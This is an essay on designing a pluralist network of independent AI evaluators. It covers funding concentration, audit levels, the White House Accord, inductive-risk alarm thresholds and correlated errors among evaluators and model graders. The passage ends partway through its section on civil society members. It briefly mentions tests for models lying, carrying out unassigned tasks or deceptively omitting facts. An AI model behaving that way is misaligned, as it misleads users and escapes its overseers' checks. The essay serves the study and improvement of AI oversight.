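# Designing a pluralist network of AI evaluators

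## Who tests AI systems today, and what a pluralist network would be

A pluralist network of AI evaluators is a proposed group of organisations that would check the safety of advanced AI systems by testing them or examining the companies that build them. The members would differ in their values, funding sources and type of institution. They would share some rules and evidence without having to agree on what the evidence means. The idea is a response to how testing works now. The companies that build and train the most capable systems, here called developers, run most of the tests themselves. The few outside evaluators depend on developers for access and on a small set of funders for money.

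In a typical evaluation, researchers give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* distinguishes tests of what a system can do, in areas such as hacking or biology, from tests for bad behaviour, such as lying or carrying out unassigned tasks. If a result is worrying, the developer can add safeguards and test again, or postpone the release. Developers often release a model with a system card, a report that includes evaluation results but sometimes gives little detail about the methods behind them. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that such reports at least identify the assessor and describe the scope, method, assessor's access, safeguards on the process and arrangements for review.

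An audit of a company covers more than a test of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines such an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. The auditor would read governance records, interview staff and check how the company guards its models against theft. The argument for this broader scope is that a badly run company can have a well-behaved model. A chatbot may refuse every dangerous request while its developer runs a less restricted version in-house, or stores the model where a thief could copy it.

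Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, which stand to gain from more auditing, but the distinction between model and company is valid regardless.

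### The evaluators and their money

The field of AI evaluation consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who spoke to NPR and runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for laws on outside verification. Anthropic and OpenAI have lately turned for support to non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Commercial firms are also entering the field. Anthropic has chosen the consultancy Accenture, which already helps it sell AI tools to businesses, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. University groups include the Stanford centre behind HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). Governments run their own institutes. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier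 AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which has built up its staff since November 2023, describes its evaluation team as among the largest in the world. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) credits Sunbird and Lelapa, which work in Africa, with high-quality evaluations, but adds that project grants alone do not sustain the capacity to keep evaluating a model as it is updated.

The most direct evidence on who runs and funds the tests comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for frontier (most advanced) models to the organisations responsible, and then to those organisations' funders. About 350 of the evaluations (68%) were internal to the developer. The rest came from a small pool of outside organisations, with the same evaluators recurring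 across developers. In some cases, developers funded the evaluators that helped assess them.

The researchers found that the outside evaluators relied on a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and governmental funders. Some overlap between funders would arise by chance in a field this small, but the money was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. This doesn't show how dangerous the overlap is, since concentration can exceed chance by a little or a lot. A designer would want to know how many evaluators would close if the largest funder left.

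The paper acknowledges that its mapping can show only what evaluators and funders disclose. System cards are a further limitation because developers write them. They omit any internal tests the developer did not disclose and any outside tests it chose not to cite. Missing internal tests make the internal share look too small, while missing outside tests make it look too large. The 68% is therefore best read as a share of the evidence developers presented at release, not of all testing.

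Even if every grant were public, a map of funders would miss some ties that could affect how hard an evaluator presses AI companies. METR uses AI companies' products for free but takes no other payment from the companies or their employees. It has disclosed that this free use, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Epoch AI's *Support Us* states that Epoch, a research group that tracks and tests AI models, holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

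A second mapping, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025), gives a rather different picture of outside work. It draws on 186 release reports by developers, 248 outside sources, and interviews with developers. The developers' reporting on social harms was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers can report with authority on some facts, such as where training data came from.

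The two studies count different things, so their figures cannot be combined, but together they complicate the claim that outsiders do too little. Plausibly, outside work is scarcest where it needs a developer's cooperation and more common where anyone with an ordinary account can do it.

### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The signatories agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards that monitor models, an internal team that checks those safeguards, an outside assessor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. For the third layer, each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White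 House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The outsider assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". That clause does not require the assessor to judge whether the controls are adequate or whether the company should release the model, so a developer could pass with weak controls that ran as it intended. The reports go to a committee of the developer's own board, and none of the four layers provides for publication.

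Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but she is right about the gap. CNBC also asks who funds the evaluators, how much access they get and whom they report to.

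The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023. Some states have gone further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

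### Four ways to organise outside scrutiny

Suppose a university laboratory, a consumer organisation, a government institute and an international body all examine the same new model. In a pluralist network, they would follow common rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest and use some of the same evidence, but each would choose its own questions and reach its own conclusions. If the laboratory thought the government institute had missed something, it would publish its reasons, and the institute could answer. A central office, or secretariat, would handle shared tasks such as admissions and assignments. None of the existing bodies described below has all of these features.

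One alternative is a single official evaluator. A state can compel a company to open its records, handle secrets, and give regulators one answer instead of four. Developers also could not shop around for a lenient examiner. But if the one evaluator has a poor method or loses its budget, no other evaluator is in place to notice the problem or continue the work. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone would have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. They favour private auditors overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several organisations would then do the testing, but one body would still decide what counts as good testing.

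Another option is a market in which developers choose their own evaluators, which is roughly what exists today. Such a market can grow fast, and a company may show more to an evaluator it has picked and trusts. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sees value in outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work "in appropriate contexts", but in a market the developer decides which contexts are appropriate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) compares this arrangement to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the credit rating agencies that rated their securities.

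The analogy is imperfect because many AI evaluators take no fee from developers. But they need developers' permission to access an unreleased model, which may give developers enough leverage over them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

Critics who work alone, such as academics or journalists testing a public product, can speak without the developer's consent, but they have only shallow access and take some personal risk. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) records a workshop in October 2024 at which many speakers agreed that outside testers needed more legal and technical protection, as well as more standardised and coordinated methods. General-purpose AI lacked the reporting channels,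 legal protections and rewards that software security already had for people who find flaws. Critics working separately may also repeat one another's tests without knowing it, or use methods so different that nobody can compare the results.

A pluralist network tries to keep the critics' freedom while adding the access and common evidence that they lack. But several examinations take more money and more of the developer's time than one. If the members disagree, a developer can advertise the most favorable report, which it cannot do when there is only one. Qualified people are also scarce. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in systems assurance with a background in nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably already crossed paths with the companies. And if the same few foundations pay every member, members may abandon their differing values the first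 time they disagree with a funder. The ICML paper's evidence suggests that a network built from today's evaluators would depend on the same few funders from the start.

Whether a pluralist network is worth its drawbacks depends a good deal on whether its evaluators make different mistakes. If they all use the same tests and share the same assumptions, four reports are little more useful than one, and a single official evaluator looks like the better choice.

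### Earlier proposals and existing bodies

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) made the most developed early case for joining evaluators together. It gave a partial list of outside evaluators as of September 2023: the Alignment Research Center (whose evaluation team later became METR), Apollo Research, Palisade Research, the RAND Corporation, Scale AI and a Stanford initiative on existential risk. It criticized evaluators working with the leading developers for appearing to look only at extreme risks and neglect other large-scale harms. It also described too little diversity and independence among evaluators, misdirected effort, barriers to sharing knowledge, and a danger of races to the bottom.

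Part of their argument is that a central body would simplify communication. In an illustrative case with 10 evaluators, 6 developers and 10 regulators, there would be 60 + 100 + 60 = 220 relationships to maintain if every organisation dealt separately with every organisation in the other two groups. If each dealt only with a central body, there would be 26. The proposed consortium would have been that body. It would have set priorities among evaluations, delegated and accredited the work, and helped coordinate the response to dangerous results.

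One large difference from a pluralist network is that developers would have been members alongside the evaluators. This makes cooperation easier, and it also gives the companies being examined a place in the body that decides what to examine. The hub reduces the number of relationships needed, but this has a similar drawback, because anyone who controls the hub gains influence over all 26.

Other proposals address single parts of the problem. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* offers nine criteria for dividing test design among governments, government contractors, grant-funded third parties and developers. The criteria are meant to identify the best actor for each evaluation, whereas a pluralist network would sometimes have several different kinds of actors work on the same one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier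 companies pay into a common fund, arguing that philanthropy is unpredictable and too small to support the field.

Two bodies already do some of what a network would do. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, has produced AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for independent evaluation. So far, the standard's effect seems to be on disclosure. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, reported under the standard that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with its Astra model before release, and that it received four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers learned about the shortfall, which has some value, but SecureBio still had to narrow its assessment.

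The other body is an intergovernmental group, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They share knowledge about measurement and try to align their practices. In December 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The network spans several continents and political systems, a diversity the non-profits lack. But every member is a government or the EU, and there is no seat for a university or civil society organisation that disputes the governments' results.

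## What evaluators with different values and methods add

Two competent evaluators can test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous without either having made a mistake. Because their values differ, they may worry about different harms, have different users in mind, or want different amounts of evidence before they warn anyone. They may also use different tests, so that each catches flaws the other misses. A pluralist network would ideally have variety in both values and methods, but it can easily have only one. For example, a civil liberties group and a defence contractor may have very different values but run the same benchmark and grade the answers with the same chatbot.

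### Where values enter an evaluation

An evaluator has to choose which harms to test for. A laboratory might spend a month checking whether a model can help design a pathogen instead of whether it gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, and neither test can show which was the better use of the time.

Many headline scores are weighted averages, so an evaluator also has to decide whose needs the weights should reflect. Suppose two evaluators correctly measure a model at 90 on coding and 50 on clear communication. One gives coding 80% of the weight and communication 20%, and reports a score of 82, while the other reverses those weights and reports 58.

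Dave and colleagues built this problem into a simulated market with six AI companies, an evaluator and 51 groups of customers. Their benchmarks, modelled on those of 2023, gave reasoning and coding more weight than the customers' needs warranted. A company that followed the scores therefore invested in a different mix of abilities from the one its customers needed. The researchers set the customers' needs by hand, so the mismatch is an assumption rather than a finding, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. When the evaluator withheld the questions and weights so that companies could not train for the test, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few, and the weights still didn't match the customers' needs.

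Evaluators must also decide how much evidence justifies an alarm, a question philosophers have argued about for decades. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) sets out the traditional ideal of value-free science, under which moral and political values may influence a scientist's choice of topic but not the assessment of evidence. Even a strict defender of this ideal could therefore let evaluators choose which harms and users to study according to their values. The argument from inductive risk aims to show that values also bear on how much evidence is enough, even though that looks more like a purely scientific question.

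### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its best-known form in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a sensible person would demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

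Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to decisions made earlier in a study, such as how to classify a borderline sample. She argued that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set the burden of proof accordingly. AI evaluators also face many borderline cases. For example, a model that leaves an awkward fact out of its report may be deceiving its user or just summarising badly. An evaluator who counts every such case as deception will catch more real deception but also make more false accusations.

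Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. On this view, an evaluator should report a 2% chance of a dangerous flaw and let regulators decide what to do. Isaac Levi objected to the same argument, saying that it confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. In his view, scientists, as scientists, need only decide what to believe, and only decisions about how to act require judging how bad a mistake would be.

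Rudner replied to the point about probabilities that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, so the problem returns. This reply isn't decisive, because a person can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a claim about it. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* concedes that the critics were right about Rudner's original argument and revises it for scientists who advise policy makers. The new argument partly concerns the form in which advisers have to communicate their results, and partly the difference between private and public decisions.

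The rebuilt version fits AI evaluators better than the original because evaluators are mostly advisers. A developer or regulator wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, and an evaluator who has to answer yes or no must decide how much doubt is acceptable in a "no". Evaluators also have to decide when to stop looking for evidence. Jeffrey's objection still supports a useful practice, which is publishing the estimate separately from the verdict.

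### How likely a danger must be to justify an alarm

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has a dangerous flaw. If the evaluator stays silent, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a missed danger. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Let *R* be the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a false alarm. Raising the alarm costs less when *pR* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to:

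*p* > 1/(1 + *R*)

Two evaluators might see the same test results and agree that *p* is 2%, but disagree about whether to raise the alarm. If one thinks a missed danger would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold is 1/101, or 1.0%, so it raises the alarm. If the other thinks a missed danger would be 20 times as bad, its threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, so it does not. Discussing the test results further would not settle the disagreement, because they already agree about the results. At *p* = 2% the break-even value of *R* is 49, which lies between their values of 20 and 100.

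The formula assumes that an alarm always averts the harm. If an evaluator with *R* = 100 expects the people it warns to avert the harm only 40% of the time, it should act as if *R* were 40. Its threshold then rises to 2.4%, so it would stay silent at 2% even though its values haven't changed.

If an evaluator published both *p* and *R* rather than only a verdict, a regulator that thinks *R* should be 60 could take the evaluator's 2% and reach its own conclusion. But *p* also involves value judgements, since it depends on how the evaluator treated borderline cases. The evaluator would need to publish those choices as well.

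### Neutral evaluators or declared values

If evaluators cannot avoid value judgements, a network could try to control those judgements or invite evaluators to compete over them. Uma Kalkar and three colleagues argue for control in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They want neutrality to be an explicit professional requirement. Under their definition, neutral evaluators may have views about AI, but they may not begin an evaluation with a preferred finding or let their commitments settle the conclusion in advance.

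Kalkar and colleagues' main argument is that experts can be biased without bad intent. Bias can affect what they notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present results. Forensic scientists developed safeguards because expertise and good intentions were not enough to prevent this, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar ones for AI. Evaluators would record a plan before testing and justify any later changes. They would keep a record that connects each finding to the evidence and decisions behind it. They would also take proficiency tests, some of them disguised as routine work.

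The authors concede that no institutional design can guarantee value-free evaluation, and they ask evaluators to make their normative choices explicit. The case for openly declared, competing values starts from the same concession, because somebody has to choose *R*. If a single neutral body chooses it, everyone else has to live with the choice, perhaps without knowing that anyone made one. If several evaluators declare different values, readers can see which conclusions they reach despite those differences. An alarm from an organisation that usually defends fast deployment is more informative than another alarm from a habitual critic. People who care about a harm are also likely to look harder for it.

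But an evaluator that looks hard for a harm can become determined to find it. An organisation founded to expose discrimination by AI, and funded by people who share that aim, has its own reasons to prefer one result. Disclosing this is of limited help, because readers who know the tester's politics still cannot tell whether the test was sound. Developers can also dismiss unwelcome findings as ideology. If every evaluator is openly partisan, there may be none that both sides trust.

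Much of this disagreement goes away if values may influence the questions and the threshold for raising an alarm, but not the handling of evidence. The safeguards that Kalkar and colleagues propose work equally well for evaluators with strong views, who need them more. The remaining disagreement is about who chooses the questions. In a pluralist network, the members would choose them. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation. They don't want evaluators to decide on their own which risks warrant regulation, partly because of worries about ideological capture.

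### Catastrophic and everyday harms

Letting lawmakers choose which risks to assess gives the choice some democratic backing, but a neutral evaluator then misses any risks the law leaves out. According to Kalkar and colleagues' survey of US legislation, Illinois now requires audits for catastrophic risks, and two federal proposals have the same focus. In Connecticut's pilot programme, the state sets the standards of risk and harm. An Ohio bill would let each evaluator choose the risks it assesses, which is closest to the pluralist approach.

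A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress shows how much a definition of risk can exclude. Kalkar and colleagues report that the bill would have the government act only on an imminent risk from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. The event would also have to be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool that wrongly cost 100,000 applicants $5,000 each would cause $500 million in damage, which is below that threshold. Even ten times the damage would not qualify, because unfair hiring is not one of the three causes. A neutral evaluator using this definition could therefore never examine the hiring tool.

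Kalkar and colleagues object that focusing on catastrophe puts an agenda set by developers ahead of known, more common harms. They want evaluations to cover effects on work and services, accessibility, and who gets the benefits and burdens of AI. Two of the four run a forum for measuring AI in real-world use, so a broader remit would create demand for their kind of work. Their view of which harms deserve more attention is a reasonable value judgement.

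Those who put catastrophe first can reasonably reply that nobody can undo a pandemic or compensate its dead, while a hiring tool leaves records and has victims who can complain, so society gets more than one chance to correct it. But a rejected applicant rarely learns why, and a harm spread thinly over many people can go on for years without anyone measuring it, so it seems wrong to expect everyday harms to be noticed without anyone looking for them.

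The alarm threshold helps explain why the two camps also disagree about evidence. Suppose a specialist in biological weapons thinks missing a real danger would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 0.1%. A specialist in discrimination might think missing a biased hiring tool is only three times as bad as wrongly accusing a fair one, which gives a threshold of 25%. They may both be applying the same rule correctly, even though the discrimination specialist would call an alarm at 0.1% speculation and the weapons specialist would call it negligent to wait for 25%.

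A network with both specialists would at least test for both harms. It would still need a way to divide a limited budget between them, and a majority of members from one camp could leave the other with little or no funding.

### How much another evaluator adds

So far, the gain from variety has been that one evaluator asks a question the others would not have asked. Having several evaluators look for the same flaws brings a separate gain, which is smaller when they tend to miss the same flaws.

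Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 30% chance of finding any given flaw. All five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one finds it about 83% of the time. Now suppose the five share tools or assumptions that make them all miss the same 40% of flaws, and each independently finds half of the rest. Each evaluator still finds 30% of all flaws, but together they find only 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 58%.

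| Evaluators | Share of flaws that at least one finds |
|---|---|
| Five, fully independent | 83% |
| Five with a shared blind spot | 58% |
| The same five, plus a sixth with the same blind spot | 59% |
| The same five, plus an independent evaluator with a 30% chance | 71% |

Adding more evaluators of the same kind can never take the total above 60%. The independent newcomer adds nearly 13 percentage points, 12 of them from inside the blind spot. Even an independent evaluator with only a 2.3% chance of finding any given flaw would add about as much as the sixth evaluator of the familiar kind, who finds 30% of flaws.

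These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the shared blind spot in AI evaluation is. The arithmetic also leaves out false alarms. If five independent evaluators each wrongly report a flaw in 5% of sound models, at least one evaluator will do so for 23% of sound models. A network could reduce false alarms by acting only when a majority agrees, but in the fully independent case this would also reduce detection from 83% to 16%. The rule for acting on split findings therefore matters as much as the number of members.

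A designer would most like to know whether separate organisations miss different things. No one has measured this directly for AI evaluators, but there is good evidence from software, where engineers once hoped to get independence by having people work separately.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and if their outputs differ, the system uses the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently, because two of them would then rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

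Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Before accepting a program, the researchers required it to pass 200 random tests, using a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. In 1984, they ran every accepted program on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

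Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

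About half of the faults found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot a case when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The specification did not cause these mistakes, and neither did shared teaching at one university, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The participant with the most experience in this kind of programming wrote a program that shared several faults with the others.

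Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Ordinary checking may also remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If something similar happens with AI, outside evaluators may also be likely to miss the flaws that survive a developer's own testing.

The experiment covered one small program, written mostly by students with little professional experience. The paper concludes that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. No case defeated more than eight of the 27 programs. Shared failures on that scale are a problem for a system that takes a vote among a few versions, but much less of a problem for a search in which one success is enough, because at least one program always got the right answer. However, the experiment could not have detected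 a mistake shared by all 27 programs and the reference program, which is what a complete blind spot would look like.

### When the grader is a model

AI evaluators have a particular reason to worry about shared mistakes. Tests can produce far more answers than people have time to read, so evaluators often use a language model to grade them. Two organisations that otherwise disagree may use the same grader, or different graders that make the same errors.

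Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models tested on one set of multiple-choice questions, the rate was about 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

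A model used as a grader will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that each model they used as a grader gave inflated scores to models weaker than itself, and in some cases especially to models from its own company. It gave stronger models scores that were too low, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself. An evaluator that uses a developer's previous model to grade the developer's new one may therefore miss errors that the two models share, even if the evaluator's funding is independent.

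Adding graders helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten graders by running five small open models with two styles of instruction each. Each grader picked the better of two responses. The average correlation between the graders' errors (*ρ*) was 0.21. The researchers calculate the effective number of independent graders as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of graders, which gives about 3.5 here. This figure describes the loss of independent information, and doesn't mean that three or four of the graders could replace all ten.

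Allowing for graders' shared errors can change what an evaluator concludes. In up to 28% of the panels of examples that Hossain and colleagues drew, one set of responses looked significantly better when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but not when they allowed for these errors.

Three of the most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were also tested as graders. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. The three models come from competing companies, but capable models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

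Mixing strong and weak graders added more independence. The errors of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of graders, from 1.9 to 3.8. But this did not always improve the verdicts. On the main dataset, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Weaker graders can outvote better ones, but in a search for flaws they can't undo a stronger evaluator's discovery. This is a good reason for a network to judge newcomers by what they add rather than by their average accuracy.

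Changing the type of grader may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated grader, and finds that the two types make correlated errors. The errors stayed correlated with each vendor's more advanced version. The researchers tested only two decision models and could not separate the possible causes, which include unstated conventions in the marking instructions and disagreement among the human raters. If the instructions are the cause, two evaluators who share a marking guide could make the same mistakes even with completely different graders.

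None of this research covered whole evaluation organisations, which also have human experts, interviews and direct access to systems. But it undermines the assumption that evaluators with different names provide separate evidence. A network could check its members directly by planting known flaws in a test model and recording who finds which, much like the hidden proficiency tests that Kalkar and colleagues propose. However, this would only test for flaws that somebody had already thought of.

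### How much evaluators should share

Even if a network recruits members with different methods, constant communication may gradually make them alike. In 2007, Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who models scientific communities, showed how this could make a group less accurate.

His model resembles a group of doctors choosing between an old drug with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know it. Each doctor prescribes the drug that currently seems better, then sees the results for their own patients and for those of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone sees everyone's results, an early run of bad luck can lead the whole group to believe the new drug is worse. They all stop prescribing it, so they get no further evidence that could correct the mistake. If each doctor sees only two colleagues' results, misleading results spread more slowly, and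 a few doctors are likely to keep using the new drug until the evidence improves. The less connected group takes longer to agree but more often ends up right.

Diversity helps when it lasts for a while. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited information or strong initial beliefs can preserve it, but that with both, the group never converges. Members of a pluralist network would have strong convictions from the start, so if they also kept their data from one another, they might never agree.

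Later work has considerably narrowed the original finding. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the model under a wider range of conditions. Zollman had given the better option a success rate of 50.1%, against 50% for the alternative. With six researchers, raising the 50.1% to 51% reduced the advantage of the loosely connected group to about 2 percentage points, and at 53% the advantage had effectively gone. It also shrank with larger groups and larger batches of data. Full sharing was never slower or more accurate than limited sharing in these simulations, but on easier problems limited sharing slowed the group down without making it more accurate. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that cutting communication is poor general advice, since a real community seldom knows which situation it is in.

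AI evaluation may be one of the hard cases, because there are few evaluators, they often have little time with a model, and some of the behaviour that worries them most is rare. But the network model is so simplified that this resemblance is only a reason for caution. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) describes further simulations in which a group reached the wrong consensus only when everyone was connected and the problem was difficult. In the same simulations, small groups cut off from the rest could also get stuck on the worse option, with no way to learn otherwise. Zollman himself calls the relationship between network structure and belief quite complex in his recent review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025).

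*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) reports some evidence from real science. Among published claims about how drugs affect genes, those from centralised communities, in which a few scientists collaborated on several papers, were much less likely to replicate. Those communities tended to use the same methods and draw on the same literature. This is a correlation, and centralised fields may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the damage comes from similar methods as much as from communication itself.

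Pressure to agree is another problem. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models scientists who prefer to act as their neighbours do, and finds that this preference generally makes the community worse at reaching an accurate consensus. An evaluator could feel such pressure from colleagues even if nobody asked it to change a finding. The network's rules should make clear that evaluators who share data are not expected to agree.

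The network could get the benefits of both separation and sharing by doing them in order. Each member would record its plan and first findings before seeing anyone else's. The members would then exchange their data and try to explain the differences. Their early work would stay independent, and they would still learn of any plain mistakes soon. However, this process could delay agreement. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) stresses that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also stop a community from settling on a successful theory quickly. With only a week or two before a release, the members might have to publish their separate findings first and compare them afterwards.

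## What academic, civil society, government and international members contribute

In 2025, several kinds of organisation tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without coordinating. Promptfoo, a Silicon Valley security firm, had put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek by the end of January, according to The Washington Times (2025). A think tank, a non-profit that tracks censorship by chatbots, and US federal agencies also ran tests. None of them needed DeepSeek's permission, because it publishes its models for anyone to download.

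*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that developers of closed models hold the data and logs that evaluators need. Access therefore depends partly on whether an evaluator has a legal mandate, staff who can handle secrets, or a name the developer wants to be associated with. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) considers outsiders such as governments and civic groups often best placed to study a system's effects on society. The category of outsiders is too broad for choosing a network's members, since a government and a consumer group may have little in common beyond not having built the model.

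### Academic members

A university's authority comes from its methods. It can't compel a developer to cooperate, but it publishes enough for others to repeat the work, and its permanent staff can usually criticize a company without losing their jobs. It also has specialists in subjects such as obstetrics or Bantu languages, whom AI evaluators rarely employ. Funding tends to come as grants or free computing credits for one project at a time. Few academics hold security clearances, and secret work is hard to combine with open publication.

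Universities are well placed to test whether a result from one setting holds in another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes a study in which a team in Barcelona did this with an AI model that reads ultrasound scans of fetuses. The researchers trained the model on Spanish scans, checked it on Danish ones, and then tried it on scans of 120 patients from hospitals in five African countries. After they adapted it with scans from a few local patients, it scored above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the team was testing its own model, which shows that a university can be independent of every AI company and still not be independent of the system it tests.

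Academics can also build tests for others to run. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The American and British governments have since used it to test a Chinese model, as described below.

Some universities also bring declared values. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *Faith Scholars and AI Experts Build Benchmarks* (2026) describes a consortium of Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities that is building tests of how models represent religion. Such tests can measure whether a model leaves religion out of an answer where a reader might reasonably expect it, which a secular laboratory probably wouldn't think to check. All four founding universities are American, though the consortium plans to add more religious communities.

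The typical academic failure is bad timing. A research project can take years, far longer than outsiders get with a model before release.

### Civil society members

Consumer groups, unions, rights organisations and think tanks speak for people or causes that AI affects. Nobody elected them, so their authority is weaker than that of a law, but people bring them complaints that never reach a laboratory. They usually have the same access to a model as any customer, and they rely on donations and foundation grants. Some employ former officials, but few can work with classified material.

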